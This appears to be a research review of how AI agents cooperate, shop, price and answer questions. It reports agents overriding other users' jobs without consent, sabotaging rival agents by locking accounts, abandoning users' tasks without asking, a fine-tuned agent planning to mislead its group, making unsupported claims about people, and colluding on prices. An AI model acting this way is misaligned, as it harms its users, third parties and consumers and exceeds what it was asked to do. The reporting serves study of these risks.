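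Willis and colleagues present these results as a sign of risk and of differences between models. The results are still far from a forecast. The models were small and ran with little reasoning. Players had two options and could not talk to each other, and their programs never changed during a game. Users could see what others earned and switch freely, whereas real users have habits, stored memories and only a vague idea of how well a neighbour's assistant is doing. The exact numbers depended on how strongly users favoured high earners, but larger groups remained riskier.

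### One agent each, or one agent for everybody

The games leave out most of an assistant's actual work, such as reading messages, using software and finding out what other people need. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested that kind of work in four simulated settings:

- researchers run jobs on a shared overnight budget that is too small for all of them;
- programmers each want a correction merged into shared software before a deadline;
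- urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments;
- friends or colleagues fill one food order or book one place to stay.

In one arrangement, a single agent, called the coordinator, received everyone's requests. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The coordinator got better results for the group in all four settings.

The gap between the teams and the coordinator was widest for the shared budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best achievable total, while the Opus 5 coordinator reached 64%. With the smaller Sonnet 5, the teams reached 12% and the coordinator 32%. Teams that could not send messages reached 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

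Selfishness explains little of this, since many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, which is fewer than two agents. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Teams also spent much of the budget on jobs that never finished. An idle agent doesn't help its own user either, so this is closer to miscoordination than to a social dilemma.

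Some agents were too active. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' agreement about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually ended with a higher group score. This makes sense in one scenario, where the users wanted almost three times as much as the budget allowed, so some jobs had to be dropped. A coordinator also drops jobs, but a user will probably mind more when a stranger's agent does it without asking.

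In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as having only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams. The request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent received it before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases. In about two thirds to three quarters of runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as deleting the dish. Claude agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support, in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues could not show that these behaviours caused the failures. They used an AI judge to identify the unsupported claims and had not checked it against human judgement.

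A coordinator can see all the information at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another test, in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were split among them. With most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached about 85%, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

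How companies build assistants may be part of the cause. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that the usual chat format has one role for "the user", and that training on people's preferences commonly reduces them to a single score. Neither gives a model much practice at weighing what several people want when their wishes differ.

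### What closed the gap

Paliskara and colleagues tried a different remedy in each setting. For the shared budget, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the score at every team size. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. A lead that could only advise was enough for this, which fits the observation that the agents had mostly been waiting for somebody to set priorities.

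Opus 5 teams merged work worth 81% of the best plan, compared with 92% for the coordinator. A team reached 97% when it had a lead and the release manager's order of priority, and the lead dropped the last item immediately. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead, so the programmers' agents did not need one.

At the clinic, helping an urgent patient meant moving a routine one, and a run succeeded only if both ended up with an appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to suggest a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. The researchers then told every agent to book a same-day visit rather than fall back on an alternative, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus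 5 teams, compared with 84.3% for their coordinator, and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, compared with 74.2% for theirs.

The result suggests that much of the teams' trouble came from not knowing that they should move a routine patient. It doesn't show that separate agents are better than a coordinator at running a clinic, because the coordinators had worked without the new instructions and might also have improved with them. Messages did not help with the teams' problem, and without the new instructions, Opus 5 teams did better when they could not message each other (81.0% against 69.5% in the runs that both kinds of team completed), although they still shared the patients' notes.

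For the group orders, allowing only a lead to pay made no difference. It helped to have the ordering software block an agent from paying while it had unread messages. Rerunning previously failed orders without any changes produced correct results in 45.5% of cases for Opus 5, compared with 73.1% when the block was added. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 30.3% and 62.3%.

### Making cooperation pay

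Better instructions help when agents don't know what to do. In a social dilemma, agents already know what would help the group, but doing it requires their users to give something up. Users can also drop an instruction, as most did with the collective instruction in the simulated populations.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to change the incentives themselves. Six language models, each told to earn as many points as possible for itself, played four social dilemmas against each other. The simplest was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Every model except the old GPT-4o nearly always acted selfishly, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms.

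Under *repetition*, the same two players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats. Cooperating throughout then earns a player 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average. A player who cheats in the first round gets 3 points for that round and 1 for each later round, for an average total of 7.

Under *reputation*, players meet a new partner every round but can see how that partner has behaved.

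A *mediator* is a third party to whom players can hand over their decisions. It might promise to cooperate on behalf of both players if both hand over their decisions, and to act selfishly on behalf of a player if only that one does. Neither player can lose by using the mediator.

With a *contract*, players agree on payments in advance. If a player who cheats a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points, cheating earns 3 − 2 = 1 point and cooperating earns 2.

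The agents drafted the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table gives average results on a scale where 0% means everyone acted selfishly and 100% means everyone cooperated. The second column gives the results after the population had shifted towards the models that earned most.

| Mechanism | Result at first | After the shift | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | nothing |
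| Reputation | 23–32% | not measured | a record of past behaviour |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | partners who expect to meet again |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | a third party that everyone trusts |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | payments that someone enforces |

Pressure to earn more ruined cooperation when there was no mechanism, as it did in Willis's large groups, but strengthened it when there was one, because cooperating had become more profitable. This is the best reason for optimism in this research. In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, but universal selfishness also remains a possible equilibrium, so agents are not guaranteed to reach the cooperative one.

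Reputation was surprisingly poor at encouraging cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and showing them more history reduced cooperation further. People seem to respond better to reputation. If future models don't improve on this, star ratings may work less well for AI agents than they do for drivers and landlords.

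Groups in these games had two or three players, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The effect of repeating a game, in particular, may not carry over to large groups. In a two-player game, a player who punishes a cheat by withholding cooperation hurts only the cheat, but in a group of 64 the same punishment also hurts 62 others.

#### One bad participant

Even a group that cooperates well can be fragile. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language-model agents use a shared resource sustainably. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later let agents in a similar setting punish one another, and found that models trained to reason tended to free ride.

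*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) describes a similar test in which one agent in each group had been trained on invented documents where people mostly use AI to exploit others. Four ordinary agents could keep their shared resource going for the full twelve simulated months. With the distrustful agent among them, all 15 groups used up the resource early, and in every run that agent's private reasoning in the first month included a plan to mislead the rest. When the added agent had instead been trained on documents about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full twelve months. A public market for assistants would contain many bad participants, so an arrangement that fails when a single agent cheats would not last long there.

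#### Talking it over

Anthropic's experiments include a case much like the restaurant's flood of requests. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Talking is not enough by itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

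Newer models did better in a harsher test. Three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and did not know about each other. With every model, agents began to sabotage their rivals, for example by locking their accounts. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in a lockout or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In some of these runs, the agents held a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers gave up. That was good for the group, but the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for without checking with them.

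### Whether an assistant's advice makes people cooperate

In the cases so far, the agents made the decisions. Most people still use assistants for advice and decide for themselves, so how that advice affects a group also matters.

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, had 1,283 people play five rounds of a collective-risk game, mostly in groups of five. Each player got 10 tokens per round, and the group needed to give an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that every player lost all the tokens they had kept that round. In some groups, players chatted with an AI for at least 30 seconds before deciding how much to give.

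Groups without an AI met the target in 3.75 of the five rounds on average. An AI that urged people to give more raised this to between 4.2 and 4.3, but the effect faded after the first round or so. An AI that urged them to give less cut it to 2.54 rounds, or to 2.04 when it tailored its arguments to the person, and this effect lasted to the end.

Players who heard the tailored selfish arguments gave 14% less on average, 5.41 tokens compared with 6.30. This took them from just above the target to just below it, so they succeeded in only about half as many rounds. Their average bonus was also lower, at $0.49 compared with $0.68, although the same advice would have slightly raised one player's earnings if nobody else had received it.

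Ordinary AI assistants can give much the same advice as a selfish one would. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, described a public goods game to two chatbots 100 times each and asked how many of 20 tokens to contribute. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 cases and all 20 tokens in 54.

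ChatGPT and Gemini were also asked for advice on a game in which four people each put up to 20 hours into a project, and the result depends on whoever works least. Each person gets 1 point for every hour they keep back and 1.6 points for every hour the least active member puts in. If all four give 20 hours, each earns 32 points, and nobody can gain by giving fewer. If all give nothing, each earns 20. Gemini recommended the full 20 hours in 95 of 100 cases, while ChatGPT recommended none in 81.

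If three members follow Gemini and one follows ChatGPT, the three earn nothing and the fourth earns 20. In the two-road example, it helped when drivers had different information and made different choices. Here a mix of advisers is the worst case, and the group would do best if all four had the same good adviser. So whether monoculture is harmful depends on whether people need to make different choices or the same one.

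Atella-Suri and Kube's main experiment studied players who were not allowed to use AI. They contributed 9.53 tokens when they knew the same rule applied to everyone, but 7.39 (22% less) when others in the group might be using AI. When others might be using it, they also put 10.4 hours into the project game instead of 12.6 and felt less close to the others. This would be an externality caused by the mere suspicion that others are using AI, even if its advice is good or nobody actually uses it. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 161 people in a University of Bonn subject pool who played each game once, and the drop in contributions is only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

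Møller and colleagues list several other studies in which AI had little or no effect on cooperation. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Jobu Babin and Chauhan in which AI advice increased contributions to a public good, although human advice increased them more. They also cite a 2017 study by Shirado and Christakis in which simple bots that behaved slightly at random helped groups of people coordinate. So an assistant can make people more cooperative, but nobody has yet shown that the effect lasts.

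### Which fixes need a central authority

Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without an authority to enforce it. Two neighbours whose agents arrange a shared driveway every week have reason to be fair, since either can stop cooperating if the other is not. Most cases where many people compete for the same thing lack this repetition. The households looking for a flat, for example, will probably never compete with each other again.

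Somebody had to write the clinic's instructions and put them into every agent, but nobody had to enforce them. Each patient wanted the same-day visit anyway, so no agent had a reason to ignore the instructions. Enforcement is necessary when an instruction requires the user to give something up, as the ten-letter limit did in the flat hunt.

The operator of the ordering platform can decide on its own to block payment until an agent has read its messages. The agents don't have to agree, and the platform doesn't have to judge whose wishes matter most. This is probably the easiest of the fixes here to introduce, but it works only against haste, because an agent can still ignore a request it has read.

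A coordinator or lead has to rank people's needs. Inside a company, a manager can set the ranking, and the software agents needed little more than that ranking. Among strangers, nobody has an obvious right to set it, and the users ranked lowest would do better with agents of their own. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems nobody designed as a whole won't always have a lead.

Mediators and contracts got the best results but have the most demanding requirements. People must trust the mediator to act as promised, and a contract between two agents does little unless someone can penalize the agent that breaks it. Anthropic observes that agents currently have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Their users can go to court, but few would do so over a restaurant booking. A payment platform could act as the authority by holding a deposit from each side and settling small disputes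 itself. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanism could also support collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that harm outsiders.

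## How prices and choices change when assistants buy, sell and bargain

Cooperation between agents harms the public when the agents belong to competing shops. Buyers get low prices only if sellers keep undercutting one another, which depends on buyers noticing who is cheapest. Assistants could make buyers much better at noticing this, but they could also be easy to steer or help sellers avoid competing.

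### Cheaper search and sharper competition

Suppose every shop in town sells the same kettle, and checking the price in one more shop takes time worth £5. A shopper already in one shop won't leave to save less than £5, so the shop can charge up to £5 more than its neighbour and still make the sale. If an agent can check for 5p, the shop can charge at most 5p more. Shoppers without an agent also benefit, as long as the shop charges everyone the same price.

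*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents will create gains of this kind by making it cheaper to search, communicate and draw up contracts. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* gives everyday examples, such as switching mobile phone carriers or negotiating a discount from an internet provider. But Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and they treat the net effect as an open empirical question.

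Lower search costs can also help customers learn which sellers are good. Suppose a caterer who can do a customer's menu is worth £100 more to the customer than it charges, and phoning to find out whether it can takes £20 worth of the customer's time. The call is worth making only if the chance of a yes is above 20%. If a few early customers were unlucky and everyone now believes the chance is 15%, nobody calls again, so nobody finds out that it is really 40%. If an agent can make the enquiry at a cost of £2, it is worth making at any chance above 2%, so customers try the caterer again. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, prove for a general model of this kind that lower search costs improve long-run learning and increase what consumers gain.

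More thorough search does not always help in the model. An agent may ask a caterer about the menu, the date and allergies all at once. If the marketplace records only that the caterer failed the check, later customers can't tell whether it was fully booked that day or never cooks vegan food, and they may give up on a good caterer. More informative search can also weaken price competition. Intuitively, a caterer that is the only one to pass every check has little reason to lower its price.

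Some field evidence supports the basic promise. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, cite an experiment by Benjamin Lu and colleagues in a real online marketplace, where some shoppers got a tool that showed the full price including fees. For these shoppers, the tool eliminated most of the overpayment caused by fees that sellers reveal late in the purchase.

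### Agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether agents can deliver these gains. It simulated markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as empanadas and free parking. A purchase was worth about twice its average price to the customer if it included everything they wanted, and nothing otherwise. Customer agents had to write to businesses to find out the details.

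When the search tool gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for consumers. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but most commercial models still did better than always buying from the cheapest business with the right items.

However, the agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The lowest rate was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

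If most buyers' agents behaved like this, a restaurant that replied in one second and asked for £24 would beat one that replied in five seconds and asked for £18. Restaurant owners would gain more from a faster reply bot than from lowering prices or improving the food. A restaurant whose staff answered messages by hand would sell almost nothing to agents. Other customers would also be worse off, because restaurants would have less reason to compete on price.

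Giving the agents more choice reduced consumers' total gain. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

These figures show which offer the agents took, but not how much users lost because the agents chose so quickly. The models are more than a year old, and the problem looks fairly easy to fix. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, or a developer could make the agent wait until it has three offers.

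### Badges, positions and rewritten descriptions

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), AI agents saw a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for "a typical person". The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. The table shows the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

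| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three models were more likely to choose products in the top row. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price without losing sales, while with Gemini it could raise its price by only 17%. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the page with a plain list of data made much difference.

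Human shoppers also favour products that appear at the top of a page or carry badges. But people's preferences differ, whereas millions of users may rely on the same model. Claude chose a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models each chose it about 25% of the time, so the watch's sales would depend on which assistant was popular. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top and market shares shifted substantially. In a real market, a seller could lose much of its business after such an update without changing anything itself.

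Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to AI shopping agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the shopping agent, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one phone case gained almost 24 points. In the experiment, only one seller at a time could do this. If all sellers did, most of the gains would have to cancel out, since market shares add up to 100%.

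A 1% price rise made agents roughly 1.6% to 2.2% less likely to choose a product, similar to estimates for human shoppers. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. So without special instructions, these agents would not have sharpened competition by putting more pressure on prices than people do. They became much more price-sensitive when the researchers told them to prioritise price, so it helps to tell the agent if price matters.

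### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

Sellers use agents too, and their agents might learn to keep prices high. Economists measure this with a profit-gain index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

It is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 when they earn as much as if a single owner set all their prices.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a standard market with four sellers of similar products. The figures here are converted into pounds and assume 1,000 potential customers and goods that cost the sellers £10 each. Under competition, each seller charges £13.31 and earns £815. If all four had a single owner, each would charge £20.54 and earn £2,011, even though some customers would stop buying. If all four charge £17, each sells about 232 items and earns about £1,627. The index is then (1,627 − 815) /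 (2,011 − 815) = 0.68.

If three sellers charge £20.54 and the fourth cuts its price to £15, the fourth earns about £3,400 and the others only about £800 each. The sellers therefore face a social dilemma, but here the public gains when they fail to cooperate. But the same sellers compete every day, so a seller may keep its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war.

Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two copies of a simple learning algorithm set prices against each other. Without communicating, the copies learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while and then returned to high ones. Critics pointed out that such algorithms need very long training and that competitors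 could easily exploit them.

Language models can keep prices high without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of cooperating. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on apparently harmless wording. Agents came close to monopoly profits when the instructions repeated that profit came first, and earned less when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A later version of the paper reports that the result holds with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

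Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause. When they replaced an agent's notes mid-run with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. However, only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' own plans mentioned a price war, so avoiding one is probably only part of the explanation.

#### Newer models

Lee had four small models compete in markets of four sellers for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each combination. The table gives some of the results, with prices converted as above.

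| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | £19.10 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.72 | £22.90 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | £15.10 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | £26.20 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | £20.80 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | £14.10 | 5 of 20 |

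The GPT sellers had the lowest index but were the worst for buyers. They usually charged more than a monopolist would, which drove away so many customers that the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. An authority that looked only at profits would mistake this for healthy competition.

Using different models did not reliably prevent high prices. Across all combinations, mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and single-model markets averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was much better for buyers, but the evidence that mixing caused this is weaker after accounting for the fact that Lee tested seven mixtures. Gemini tended to raise prices because it always opened at £30 and settled at a higher price than Claude or DeepSeek.

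Lee's sellers also did little to punish rivals for undercutting them. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini cut their prices only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them. DeepSeek took advantage of this by charging slightly less, and earned the most in mixed markets. The high prices seem to come partly from agents that stopped reacting to rivals, and a real competitor could exploit that.

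How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest gets every customer and theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents could still keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round, but they moved towards competitive prices when they saw a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds. An older algorithm without a language model also kept prices high when it played against itself, so the problem is not unique to language models.

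Sellers' agents may also be able to talk to each other. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models from every major developer formed explicit cartels in a simulated market when they had an optional chat channel. This is ordinary price fixing, which is illegal when people do it. Tacit collusion is harder to prosecute because there is no agreement to prove. Telling agents not to collude may not work. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a ban in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but an outside mechanism that enforced the rules did.

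### When platforms and sellers exploit the same agent

A shopping platform and its sellers can both profit from the biases of a buyer's AI agent. The platform decides which products appear at the top, and the sellers write the descriptions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) describes what happens when each side separately learns to exploit the same agent. This collusion is called "vertical" because the platform and sellers operate at different stages of the chain between producer and customer and do not compete with each other.

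Affonso simulated one platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The buyer's agent was a formula with biases based on studies such as Allouah's and Bansal's. Affonso measured consumers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and compared it with a fair market where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers did not manipulate their descriptions:

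- When only the sellers learned, consumers' gain rose by 9.6%.
- When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0%.
- When both learned, it fell by 37.1%.

If the two effects had added up, the loss would have been 17.4%. The combined loss is larger because a persuasive description helps a product more when it is ranked near the top, and the platform learned to give the top places to sellers who paid for them. When the platform ranked by quality, better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions, so persuasion steered the agent towards good products. Sellers' manipulation still helped consumers when payments made up two thirds of the ranking, and hurt them only when payments alone determined it.

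A platform could therefore prevent most of the harm by giving quality some weight. The exact threshold probably depends on the model's assumptions, as does the benefit when sellers act alone, which assumes that better products earn higher margins. Affonso also assumes that position matters 8 to 10 times as much as the differences in quality and price between products. Real agents may be less biased than that. Allouah estimates that moving a product from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much to Claude as an extra quarter of a star in its rating, and less to the other two AI models.

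The word "collusion" is also somewhat misleading here, because the two sides' interests align. Neither responds to what the other does or needs to punish it for defecting, as two colluding petrol stations would. That makes the problem harder to prosecute and probably harder to get rid of.

### Who keeps the savings

An assistant that shops perfectly for its user can still raise prices for other people. Suppose a car rental firm makes $10 per customer from an extra that customers pay for unless they cancel it in time. Half the customers get an assistant that always cancels. The firm now makes an average of $5 less per customer, and if competition had already cut its profit to zero, it has to raise its rental price by $5. Customers with assistants save $10 and pay $5 more, so they gain $5. Customers without assistants still pay for the extra as well as the higher price, so they lose $5.

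Huang and Xiao tested this prediction in a simulated rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. Half of the renters received an assistant. The sellers could change their rates and fees, hide the fees in the small print, or make cancelling difficult.

While sellers kept their terms fixed, assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70, with $5.00 coming from lower bills and $3.70 from getting a car at all. Unassisted renters failed to get one about one day in six and had to take expensive taxis.

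Renters who never had an assistant paid only $0.38 more a day, with a 95% confidence interval from about −$0.60 to +$1.30. Sellers raised their daily rates by $4.40, but they also cut their fees, sometimes to zero. When a seller dropped a fee, unassisted renters no longer faced it either, and they paid for the extra in far fewer rentals than before.

This result is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The first ten simulated markets showed a burden of $1.71 on unassisted renters, just large enough to distinguish from zero. The next twenty showed a saving of $0.28, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers pooled all thirty, as they had planned before running the second batch.

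The effect on unassisted renters also depended on how the sellers behaved. When sellers and renters followed fixed rules based on the models' measured behaviour, unassisted renters paid $3.60 more a day. When a different family of models played all the roles, they paid $4.70 less, because those sellers charged few fees in the first place.

Sellers can also resist by making cancellation harder. Assistants with permission to act raised timely cancellations from 36% to 97%, but only 13% succeeded when the seller accepted cancellations by phone alone. Assistants that could only give advice did almost as well as those that could act, at 93%.

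The simulated renters opened the fine print far more often than real people do. They opened it on 83% of days, while only between 0.1% and 1% of real shoppers did so in a study of software licences. In a version with renters who didn't read the fine print, half the sellers obstructed cancellation, and unassisted renters paid an estimated $5.60 more a day, although this estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Real unassisted customers could therefore fare worse than the main result suggests.

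### Bargaining between unequal agents

Haggling differs from search because, once a deal is certain, any money the buyer saves comes from the seller. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested negotiations between agents representing buyers and sellers, and found that users with less capable agents lost significant amounts of money against stronger ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) notes that agents in those tests also ignored their users' budgets or failed to reach deals that would have suited both sides. In its own experiments with leading models of the time, such weaknesses persisted despite the models' better capabilities.

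A small field trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, suggests the same. Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, with no human approving the individual steps. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

Paying for a better agent may not help once everyone does it. Suppose a seller would accept £60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £100. With equally good agents, they settle on £80. A better agent costs £3 and moves the price £8 in its user's favour. If only one of them upgrades, that person gains £5 and the other loses £8. If both upgrade, the price is £80 again and each is £3 worse off. This is another social dilemma, and only the firm that sells the agents gains from it.

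Agents may also reveal how much their users are willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had agents shop for headphones on behalf of invented customers with spending limits from $50 to $500. Some agents received only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often. Others were given a dollar limit and told to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and guessed the limit.

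When a customer's limit was $100 higher, the guess rose by $100 on average with the descriptions, but by only $21 with the secret number. Deleting details such as the customer's job from the conversation barely helped, because the agent's questions still revealed what the customer was like. For example, an agent for a careful student deliberates over a $40 difference, while one for a wealthy music lover asks about sound quality.

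A seller could use such guesses to charge each customer close to their spending limit, and an agent that understands its user well would then put that user at a disadvantage. However, nobody in the experiment charged personal prices. The researchers also wrote each description to fit a certain limit, and a real person's job and habits are a weaker guide to how much they will spend on headphones.

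### What real markets show so far

The field evidence on pricing mostly concerns older software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Leon Musolff (2022) found patterns consistent with tacit collusion on Amazon, where automatic repricing is widespread. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, though firms with growing markups may also be more likely to buy such tools. None of these studies tests whether language models collude in real markets. The question is becoming practical because Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have recently adopted generative AI for pricing.

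Lucier and colleagues cite retail experiments by Fang and colleagues (2026) in which AI tools led more visitors to buy. This fits the idea that the tools make searching easier, but it does not prove that buyers got better deals.

The laboratory results may not carry over to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models, instructions and information, and update their prices at different intervals. Real sellers' costs also change, managers can override an agent, and a new competitor can enter when prices are high. These differences should make tacit collusion harder, although sellers who want high prices could choose the setup that produces them.

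The pricing experiments also mostly leave out buyers' agents. In Lee's market, a formula sets how readily customers switch to a cheaper seller. Supporters of shopping agents hope they will lower prices by making customers more sensitive to price differences. If agents made customers five times as sensitive, the competitive price in the example above would fall from £13.31 to about £10.67, and each seller would earn only about £167.

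But the sellers would then have more reason to collude. By colluding, they could still charge about £19 and earn about £2,190 each, which is 13 times the competitive profit instead of two and a half times. Each seller would also have more reason to undercut the others, since it would nearly triple its profit if it alone cut its price to £18. Better shopping agents would therefore save buyers a lot if sellers' agents undercut each other, and much less if they learned not to.

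## How false claims get into assistants' answers, and how often

Far more people ask assistants questions than let them shop. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about four in ten US adults said they use chatbots to search for information. In the Reuters Institute's latest international survey, 10% of people used chatbots for news, up three points from a year earlier (Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) gives 16% for people under 35). Researchers have tested assistants' answers in several large audits and found error rates from 7% to 90%. The rates vary mostly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

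### From the question to the reply

False claims can get into an assistant's answer at every stage of producing it. The assistant either answers from what its model learned in training or searches the web first, which engineers call retrieval. If it searches, it then writes a reply based on some of the pages it found and usually adds links.

Some false claims are already in the user's question. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them corrected the premise.

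Assistants can also make false claims when they try to correct the user. When a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they hadn't been and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. This example is from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.

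A model can also make things up. OpenAI researchers cited in the same study argue that the usual training and tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average.

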